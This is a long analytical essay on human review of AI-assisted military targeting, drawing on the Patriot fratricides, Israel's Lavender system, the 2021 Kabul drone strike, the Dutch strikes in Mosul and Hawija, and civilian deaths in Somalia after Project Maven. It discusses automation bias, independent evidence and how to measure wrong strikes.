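The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. Scharre describes both cases, drawing on Army researchers and a Pentagon advisory board.

On 24 March a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The battery could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, and the Tornado's crew died. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

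After this, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators could not establish why it hit that jet. The jet may have been nearby when the missile began searching for a target, in which case the battery never mistook the jet itself for a missile.

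The two operators needed different kinds of help. The one who approved the shot at the Tornado saw a wrong label and no friendly signal, so rereading the screen would have achieved little. Someone needed to check with whoever was tracking British flights. The operator in April faced a false track and also didn't know what the battery would do when it came to "ready". Better training or a clearer display could have made that clear even if the false track remained.

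Scharre argues that human control still prevented something much worse. The invasion involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, so even a rare fault had many chances to recur. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. A battery that nobody could stop might have kept shooting at friendly jets until it ran out of missiles.

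This is plausible, although nobody can test it. But the operators deserve little of the credit, since one approved a wrong shot and another triggered one by accident. The decision to put the other batteries on standby was more important. Gaube and colleagues would call this oversight of the whole system rather than of one output. The decision could be made so soon because the loss of a friendly jet is hard to overlook, whereas a force may take months to learn that it has bombed the wrong house, if it ever does.

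Air-defence crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The downed jet's crew ejected and survived.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriots were defending against attacks they thought were imminent. People who review names from Israel's Lavender system usually have no such reason to hurry. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes a +972 Magazine report in which a source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

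At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian whose phone use and contacts happened to resemble a fighter's, which is the error a reviewer most needs to find.

Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds for review were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the +972 source described how long people usually spent, not how long they were allowed. Practice may also have varied between units, and one anonymous source can't establish what was typical.

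If commanders did set the required confidence level, they made an important human decision before any name reached a reviewer. Lowering the level adds names backed by weaker evidence to the list, and a reviewer who checks only whether the target is male will approve nearly all of them.

More time alone would not solve this. Suppose a shopkeeper takes over a phone from a cousin who belongs to an armed group, and Lavender gives the shopkeeper a high score. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on the same phone records will mostly learn why the score is high. To find the mistake, the reviewer needs another source, such as a recording of the shopkeeper's voice or an informant who knows him.

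### How often people follow bad advice

These cases show that people sometimes accept a machine's mistakes, but not how often. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure this in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier half of the rounds, in which participants could see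 enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows are shares of all trials, so the total for the third row includes trials in which the advice was right, and the total for the fourth includes trials in which it was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8% of trials with wrong advice, and members of the public in 18%.

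The cadets therefore followed bad advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and education about AI explain much of the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier. The public's practice scores were also close to what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference.

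The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public's rate was almost the same in both conditions. This suggests that a force can improve human review by giving reviewers honest information about a system's testing, if they have learned to use that information.

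The fourth row suggests that people distrust good advice far more than they follow bad advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion, but the figures may exaggerate it. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of their rounds, which implies about 519 easier rounds with advice. The comparison contains nearly as many trials, 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who first answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

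The experiment also gave participants two advantages that many reviewers lack. They could see the aircraft for themselves, and they committed to an answer before they learned the AI's answer. An officer who opens a target file usually sees the machine's label first. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Such errors may have contributed to what happened at Minab.

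Experienced officers did poorly in a more realistic test from 1993, which Heller describes. Naval officers trained in air defence assessed incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios, using radar emissions, flight schedules, intercepted conversations and responses to warnings. They gave too little weight to how reliable each source was and remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experience made almost no difference. The study tested how officers handle conflicting evidence, which is what went wrong on the *Vincennes*, but not how they handle advice from AI.

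The naval study gives reason to doubt that cadets who judge single images well will do equally well in combat. Better machines may also make errors harder to catch. A research review cited by both Kahn and colleagues and Heller found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. According to Heller, warnings that a machine can be wrong don't reliably help and may make people distrust it too much. Kahn and colleagues point to more promising research on designs that require people to verify the machine's output independently.

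### Certifying the weapon or controlling the attack

Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, concludes from this kind of research that people should not control each attack. In his view, critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm, whereas real soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry. Attempts to train people out of their biases have mostly failed. A person supervising a machine must also watch a screen for hours and then make a difficult decision in seconds. Faster weapons and drone swarms will make this harder.

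Heller also doubts that compassion offers much protection, because mercy rarely saves a farmer whom a soldier sincerely takes for an attacker. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. CNA's figure for Afghanistan is about half.

He therefore wants people to make their decisions earlier, an idea he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings, who calls it "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, people would choose a lawful target or type of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. These people can make mistakes too, but they have time to think and are not under fire.

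The reforms in Afghanistan give this argument some support, since they also moved decisions to before an engagement. But time and calm are not enough to ensure that people catch and fix errors. The people who reviewed the school in Minab had years to do it. The Patriot's trouble in recognising friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises before 2003, and the Pentagon's advisers were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Certification also can't account for facts that emerge afterwards. No test of the missile in Kosovo would have revealed a church at the coordinates.

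Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, objects to the comparison itself, because armed forces mostly plan to use people and machines together, and each influences the other's mistakes. People choose the training data, label it and decide what a target looks like. The software then shapes what its users see and which options they consider. Bo calls it a "forced error" when a person makes the final mistake but earlier choices in the system made it almost inevitable. The operator's approval of the shot at the Tornado may be an example.

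Bo also questions whether Heller can know that machines will do better, since armed forces publish too little about human targeting errors for a baseline. Another danger is blaming the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, investigators and the public held pilots responsible even though automation had taken over much of the flying.

Bo's account fits the cases better, because it is hard to say whether a person or a machine caused any of them. But it doesn't refute Heller's point about timing. If earlier choices force people into errors, that is another reason to put more effort into those choices. Bo also doesn't claim that a person at the end of the process is enough, and she notes that such a person may exercise no real judgment.

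Their arguments are compatible with certifying the whole team instead of the weapon alone. A force could test the software with its actual operators, displays and time limits. In an exercise, it could plant 50 wrong targets among 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject when they have 20 seconds and when they have ten minutes. If the reviewers miss nearly all of them even with ten minutes, they need different information, and more time would mostly delay the same decision.

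### Which errors a reviewer can catch

A reviewer who sees only the machine's own record can catch errors that show up in it, such as data that contradict the label or a conclusion that makes no sense. An error that leaves the record consistent is much harder to catch without separate evidence.

| Error | With only the machine's record | With separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The data contradict what people believe (*Vincennes*) | Yes, if the reviewer looks at the data | Yes, if the other source speaks up, as the *Sides* did not |
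| The conclusion makes no sense (Petrov's five missiles) | Yes, if the reviewer knows the wider situation | Yes |
| The label is wrong but nothing contradicts it (the Tornado) | Unlikely | Yes, if someone can check friendly flights in time |
| The coordinates point to something else (the church) | Unlikely | Yes, with a live picture and a way to abort |
| A civilian's behaviour matches the profile (Lavender) | Unlikely | Sometimes, because a picture can't show whom he works for |

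Evidence is independent only if it has a different origin. The task force commander in 1988 was on another ship, but everything he knew about the plane came from the *Vincennes*. A new satellite image isn't fully independent either if the analyst already knows the database lists a naval base. The analyst may see a base because of the label, just as the drone crew at Uruzgan saw fighters. Asking the analyst to describe the building before opening the file would make the second opinion more useful.

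A reviewer with separate evidence also needs to know what to do when that evidence contradicts the machine's answer. For a fixed target such as a building, the sensible rule is to hold fire until someone has resolved the disagreement, which may take a day. A ship's crew can't wait that long if a missile may be on its way. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a mode that allows them to fire without approval. Before switching that mode on, a crew needs to find out which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby.

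## Knowing where better information stops helping

Separate evidence protects people only if it reaches somebody before the strike and that person reads it correctly. Outdated records, secrecy between allies, failed radio links and enemy deception can prevent this, though each problem has a partial remedy. A harder problem is that sensors mostly record how people look and what they do, while an attacker often needs to know their role or intentions.

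### Records that go out of date

On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the campus of the University of Mosul in Iraq. The American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) had listed it as an ISIS headquarters. Ten years later, the Dutch defence minister acknowledged in a letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2026), that the strike had very probably killed seven civilians. Two families had gone to the building to move their belongings to another home.

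The intelligence dated from 1 February and was 50 days old, which was within the coalition's still-classified time limit. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* treats the intelligence's age as the decisive flaw, because the use of a building in a war zone can change from hour to hour.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence is less sure that newer intelligence would have saved the families. Its full investigation, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), found that the coalition had wrongly treated two adjoining buildings as one target, although a wall stood between them. The coalition's file also described an ISIS guard post that kept civilians out, but evidence investigators later gathered in Iraq suggested there was none. Some of the file may therefore have been wrong from the start, and an update from the same sources could have repeated the mistake.

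The Netherlands now plans to set its own age limits for intelligence before each mission. The minister wants these to depend partly on whether an object is military by nature or only by use, since use can change sooner, as when a family moves into an empty office in an afternoon. A sensible limit might allow weeks for a bunker but only hours for a requisitioned house. Even a limit of a few hours won't protect people who arrive just before the bomb, so the crew also needs a live view of the building and a way to abort the strike.

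### Secrets between allies

The Dutch relied on American intelligence in Mosul, as they had in a much deadlier strike the year before. That 2015 strike, on an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) summarises an official commission's findings that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and no means of verifying what the Americans gave them. The commission also found that the Dutch officer who could veto the country's strikes had no military lawyer to consult.

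This resulted from how the coalition shared its secrets. The United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners chose and developed the targets, then passed them to other countries to attack. The Dutch officer was therefore a human in the loop who had formal authority to refuse a target but very little information for deciding whether to do so.

Allies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because a full target file can expose an informant or reveal what a satellite can see. But they can often share a conclusion without its source, such as that displaced families are living around a factory. The Dutch may not have needed an ally to tell them this, since the commission concluded, according to the peace organisation PAX, that the Netherlands could and should have known the area was populated.

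The Dutch have since committed to having intelligence and legal experts examine every strike. The minister accepts that some dependence on allies will remain, but a country can still decide what it must know before taking part and decline if it isn't told. That remedy would not have helped at Minab, where two American tools were not linked.

### Links that fail

A force may have correct information but be unable to send it to the weapon. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that once a weapon has flown out of its operator's communication range, nobody may be able to stop a mistaken attack. Jamming can have the same effect at much shorter range.

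A lost link disables both safeguards at once. Suppose a drone has lost its link and is flying towards a fuel depot when an aid convoy stops there for the night. Headquarters hears about the convoy within a minute, but it can't send the drone this information or an order to turn back.

The best remedy is to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. It could break off the attack or strike only a target that a person has already chosen. Breaking off is safer for civilians, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon just by jamming it. Forces that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to build weapons that continue without a link. If they do, they should at least keep the flights short and send the weapons only to places that someone has recently checked.

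### Enemies who set out to mislead

Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines had to get past a system trained to detect Marines. Their tricks included somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box and pretending to be a fir tree. The system failed to detect them, although a human guard would probably have noticed a moving tree.

Deception can also make one object look like another. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and recognition software classified the apple as an iPod. The article covers a report on military data problems by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN's disarmament research institute. Holland Michel worries about how such errors spread. If false data led a reconnaissance drone to report that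 an area had almost no civilians, soldiers acting on that report would have no reason to doubt it and might have no time to check.

Misusing a protected vehicle can endanger others like it even after the attacking force discovers the trick. Viveros Álvarez (2024), a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that if fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a system might start to treat all of them as legitimate targets. Soldiers can draw the same conclusion, but software could spread the new rule across a whole front in a day.

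A force can make deception harder by combining sources that the enemy would have to fool in different ways, such as a camera, a radar and a person on the ground. It can also have its own staff try to fool the software before the enemy does. Neither measure will work indefinitely, because the enemy will keep looking for new ways to deceive it.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Software can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, according to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such differences are common in war, partly because developers have little data from real combat.

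A camera trained in the desert glare of an American missile range might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, according to Popular Science. In October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company gave a video demonstration of software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

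Soldiers can watch for a mistake only if testing has revealed it. Otherwise, an infrared sensor might, for example, register a cluster of hot radiators as a group of people, and the soldiers might learn of the error only after they had fired.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders specify when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system. They also recommend that units requalify regularly and record every failure. This is good advice, but following it would often mean switching the software off in an unfamiliar place, where a force may have few other sources of information and want the software most.

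### More reports and more false alarms

Many of these remedies add sources, which can overload the people who have to assess them. In the 36 hours before a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American leaders there received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a press briefing, gives the figure. That averages more than one report every 36 minutes, on top of live video from several drones. An official quoted by TribLive described the forces as under stress and flooded with information.

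More analysts would help, and so would software that sorts the reports and picks out what matters. But software that searches for something rare will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is quite accurate.

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which 1% are military. It flags 95% of the 100 military objects, which gives 95 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian objects, which gives 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flagged objects, or 16%, are military. But an officer who hears that the classifier is "95% accurate" could easily believe that a flagged object has a 95% chance of being military.

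Improving the classifier helps less than one might expect. If it flagged 99% of the military objects and only 1% of the civilian ones, it would flag 99 of each, so half of its flags would still be wrong. Searching an area with a higher share of military objects can help more. If 10% of the objects were military, about 68% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

A second source can make a large difference, but only if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's:

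| Evidence behind each flag | Military objects | Civilian objects | Share that is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Classifier and an independent source with the same error rates | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Classifier and a source that repeats 80% of its false alarms | 95 | 396 | 19% |

The independent source removes 470 civilian objects from the list and only five military ones. The correlated source, which is no less accurate overall, removes just 99 civilian objects. It mostly agrees because it makes the same mistakes, so its agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

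Correlated sources are easy to create by accident, for instance when two intelligence reports repeat the same informant.

Even at 78%, about one object in five is wrong, which is a poor basis for an attack. A third independent source with the same error rates would bring the share to nearly 99%, but it is hard to find three sources that really are independent. Checking also takes time. If a person needs 20 minutes for each of the 590 original flags, the work will take almost 200 hours.

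### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The Kabul strike shows that many observations can provide little more evidence than one. It took place in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, after an attack at the airport on 26 August killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Intelligence suggested that ISIS-K, Islamic State's Afghan branch, was about to attack again and would use a white Toyota Corolla. The Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike* notes that this model was very common in Kabul.

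On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. The drones followed him for the next eight hours, and the team controlling the strike read one ordinary event after another as part of a plot:

- *A bag.* A man at the compound handed over a computer bag. The attacker on 26 August had used one, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* quotes the chief investigator as saying that the exchange "wasn't lost on people".
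- *A delivery.* Shortly after 11:00, the men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound. At about the same time, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. The compound was the aid group's headquarters, but commanders did not know that, according to the NZ Herald.
- *Heavy containers.* In the afternoon, the men loaded the car with what analysts took for explosives. They were probably containers of water.
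- *The route.* Ahmadi dropped off his colleagues and drove closer to the airport than he had been all day, because he lived there.

At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home. It killed ten civilians, three men and seven children, according to the US Department of Defense's summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the investigation and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

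Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound and that the team had wrongly connected it to this car and this house. Rockets were fired at the airport from the first compound less than a day later, which gives his view some support, since the military may have been right about the compound even though it was wrong about the visitor. More than 60 reports were in circulation and the car made many stops, so at least one report was likely to match something the driver did.

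More footage did not correct the belief, because the same people interpreted each new scene with the same expectation. In the table's terms, the eight hours of footage were like a series of correlated sources. The video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but "they 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, as quoted by CBS News.

A separate source did contradict the team, but too late. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that just after the military fired, the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car.

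General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but also said that his forces had no time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements could be true, since his forces followed the car for a long time, but eight hours gave them little chance to learn what normally happened at an address. After watching the headquarters for a few days, analysts might have recognised staff arriving for work and carrying water.

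Said looked for facts the team should have had and found few that "would have made a difference", as the Washington Examiner quotes him. His finding is hard to accept without seeing the classified report. The team was missing a street address rather than another hour of video. If it had known that the second compound belonged to an aid group, a working day would have been an obvious explanation for colleagues sharing a car, stopping at an office and loading containers.

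After the strike, commanders still believed that the car had carried explosives. They thought they had seen a second explosion and took it as a sign that they were right. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

Said recommended better information sharing, better checks for civilians and a "red team". Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) describes the red team as people who sit with the strike team and question its conclusions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says it is hard to imagine why the military hadn't introduced something so basic long before. A red team could have pointed out how ordinary the day looked. But Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said's reviewers worked from the same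 data as the strike team. A red team limited to that data could not have supplied the address either. To do so, it would need its own sources, and it would also need the power to delay a strike.

### What sensors don't record

A sharper picture of Ahmadi's car would have shown the containers more clearly, and a chemical sensor might have ruled out explosives. But many cases depend on a person's intent, which neither a camera nor a chemical sensor can detect. Two men may each drive a van full of gas cylinders across a city, one to sell them and the other to build a bomb, and the vans may look and move exactly alike until the second man starts building it.

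Probasco and colleagues similarly distinguish predictions based on physical laws from those that involve people. Software can predict where a missile will land because physics governs its flight, but it has no comparable model of where a driver will go next or why. Some uncertainty about an enemy's plans will remain however much data a force collects. They add that few military models outside physics have ever been adequately validated.

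Without direct evidence of a person's role, software has to rely on signs that often accompany it. Viveros Álvarez worries that a system trained to find an enemy commander's collaborators could pick out people who merely went to the same school as the commander. The data about their schooling could be completely accurate. Collecting more of it could lead the system to pick out even more innocent people with similar connections.

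Human review has the same problem. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat to security staff, who then watch the video and see no weapon. This check works because a weapon would be visible. If the software had flagged the person as a courier for an armed group, the staff might have learned nothing from the same video.

Cameras above a city also can't see through roofs. Just Security cites an internal American review of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. In 19 of those cases, assessments based on aerial video had missed the casualties. Those assessments were made after the strikes, but cameras are unlikely to be much better at finding people indoors beforehand.

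This limit is not absolute. Neighbours may know who lives in a house, and an intercepted call may reveal someone's plans, though people also lie, gossip and settle scores. The limit also matters less in a war between regular armies, whose soldiers wear uniforms.

### Restraint when speed is the aim

People who put information first can accept all of these limits. In their view, an attacker who lacks a fact should look for it and hold fire if they can't find it. The legal presumption that doubtful targets are civilian supports this view. Crootof, who wants the Pentagon to redesign its targeting process, thinks careful design can mitigate most of the problems that AI adds.

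This reply is strong when the target can wait. Nothing in the Dutch accounts suggests that the building in Mosul had to be hit on 22 March. If the coalition had needed another week to find out who lived there, the delay would probably have done little military harm.

Kabul is a harder case, because people could also have died if the military had held fire. Said asked reporters to imagine that the threat had been real and nobody had acted. But there were other ways to protect the airport than attacking the car. McKenzie said his forces had already closed the gates, where people were most exposed, and he thought this had made an attack harder. Closing the gates also slowed the evacuation, so commanders could not have kept them closed for long, but it could have given them time to find out who the driver was.

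The reply is weakest when a military treats speed as an advantage in itself. Just Security describes a new American emphasis on "lethality", speed and scale, and Probasco and colleagues quote an Australian statement that adversaries with AI are expected to make decisions much faster. A commander who believes this will see every check as time given to the enemy, and restraint as a disadvantage even when waiting would do no harm.

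AI could ease the conflict by making checks faster too. If the independent source in the table were another automated system, it might review all 590 flags in minutes instead of 200 hours. The force would miss five military targets and spare 470 civilian objects, which would be an excellent trade even when time is short. But this works only for facts that a database or sensor already holds. If a check requires a week of new video, the force still has to spend a week recording it, however quickly a computer can search it.

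A force that wants to move fast could therefore sort its targets by what it needs to know about them. It can often identify a tank column or an incoming missile from sensor data, and delay may be dangerous. The status of a house, a car or a man with a phone usually depends on use or intent, which takes longer to check. Commanders could allow quick attacks on the first kind of target and require a recent, independent check for the second, except in immediate self-defence. The scope of that exception matters, because the military classed a strike in Kabul as self-defence even though it followed eight hours of surveillance.

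## Measuring whether wrong strikes have fallen

Requiring an independent check before a force bombs a house is worth the delay only if the check finds enough errors. To find out whether it does, the force has to count its wrong strikes and know how many targets it considered and what else changed over the same period. A simple model helps explain why, and American strikes in Somalia show how hard the numbers are to get.

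### A model with invented numbers

The model follows targets from a proposed list to the strike:

*Wrong strikes = nominations × share wrong × (1 − share caught by data checks) × (1 − share of the rest caught by reviewers)*

Suppose analysts and software nominate 1,000 targets and 3% of them are wrong (for example, a building listed as a barracks is now a school). These numbers and the catch rates in the table are illustrative.

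| Checks | Nominations | Wrong nominations | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| A reviewer who sees the same record and catches 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 27 |
| A data refresh that catches 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 12 |
| The refresh, then a reviewer who catches half of the rest | 1,000 | 30 | 6 |
| The same two checks with five times the nominations | 5,000 | 150 | 30 |

To catch half of the remaining errors, a reviewer needs a source outside the refreshed file, such as a contact in the town. A reviewer who still caught only 10% would leave about 11 wrong strikes instead of six.

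In the last row, 0.6% of nominations end in a wrong strike, compared with 3% without checks. The force could truthfully say its targeting had become five times more accurate, although it would hit just as many wrong targets as it did with no checks and a shorter list.

A longer list can also make the checks worse. If the same officers review five times as many targets in the same hours, each review shrinks from twenty minutes to four. If they then catch 10% of the remaining errors instead of 50%, 54 wrong strikes get through.

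Armed forces are already working with far fewer people per target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In this year's war with Iran, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare reports. The share of wrong targets is not public, but each tenth of a percentage point would mean about 13 wrong targets.

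The model is also crude because it counts a strike on an empty shed the same as a strike on a full school, and it leaves out the real military targets that strict checks reject.

### When two checks share a source

Testing each check separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong figure for the errors that remain. Suppose a data refresh catches 60% of errors and a reviewer catches 50%. Together they leave 40% × 50%, or 20%, only if the reviewer is as good at finding the errors that the refresh missed as at finding errors in general.

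Suppose 20 of the 30 wrong targets are buildings with visible changes, such as a new playground. The other ten look the same from above, but the soldiers have left and families have moved in. The refresh uses a new satellite image and catches 18 of the 20 visible changes. In a separate test, a reviewer with the same image catches 15 of the 30 errors, all among the 20 visible changes.

Multiplying the two results gives a prediction of six wrong strikes. But when the reviewer works after the refresh, only two visible errors are left to find, and even if the reviewer finds both, the ten buildings occupied by families are still on the list.

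The last term in the formula is therefore the share of *remaining* errors that reviewers catch. A force can measure it only by testing reviewers on targets that have already passed the data check, because their scores on the original list are a poor measure of this share.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The best-known attempt to compare real strikes before and after AI arrived concerns Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years with drones and special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Project Maven's software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The software detected objects such as people and vehicles in drone video.

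Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with Airwars, compares the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike and the changes in this table follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
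|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. The 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

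The higher toll per strike may be due to chance. Counting harmful strikes tests this better than counting deaths, because deaths from the same bomb are not independent events. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten.

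"More than 1 in 5" could mean a few more than 31 harmful strikes, but even 35 would not change the conclusion. The later period would need about 41 harmful strikes to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The risk may still have changed. With nine and 31 harmful strikes, the data fit anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17. Reliably detecting a true rise from 14% to 20% would take roughly 600 strikes in each period. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia* reports only 219 strikes in Somalia during President Trump's whole first term.

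One disputed incident shows how fragile the comparison is. On 6 December 2017, a truck carrying suspected al-Shabaab fighters exploded in the hamlet of Illimey, killing five civilians, including two children. Amnesty International thought an American air strike was the most plausible cause, but US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations there, said the incident didn't match its records.

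The incident took place in the same month Maven arrived, and it isn't clear from the published totals whether Airwars counted it, or in which period. If Airwars counted the five deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one cuts the rise in deaths per strike from 32% to about 5%. If it counted them in the earlier period, moving them to the later one increases the rise to about 72%.

### The rules changed first

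On 30 March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Amnesty International, the new directive allowed American forces to attack anyone they were "reasonably certain" belonged to an armed group, and to accept civilian deaths that the law of war allowed.

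Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded American special forces in Africa, told Amnesty International that men of military age were now targetable if they were in certain areas and near known al-Shabaab members. AFRICOM replied that this did not accurately reflect its standards. Bot Mutiny lists two other changes that The Intercept reported: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

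Looser rules can explain both parts of the increase in deaths. Commanders who need less evidence can approve more strikes, and because the additional strikes are based on weaker evidence, a larger share of them is likely to be wrong.

The timing also suggests that the rules affected the number of strikes more than the software did. Amnesty International's *USA/Somalia* counts 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the five years from 2012 to 2016, and 47 in 2018. The monthly rate was therefore almost the same in the months after the rules changed (3.8) as in Maven's first full year (3.9). It rose to 5.3 in 2019, when the official count was 63 strikes, and Maven might have contributed to that rise.

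A fairer comparison would start in April 2017, so that both periods fell under the looser rules. But the earlier period would then contain only about 34 strikes, far too few to detect a modest change in risk.

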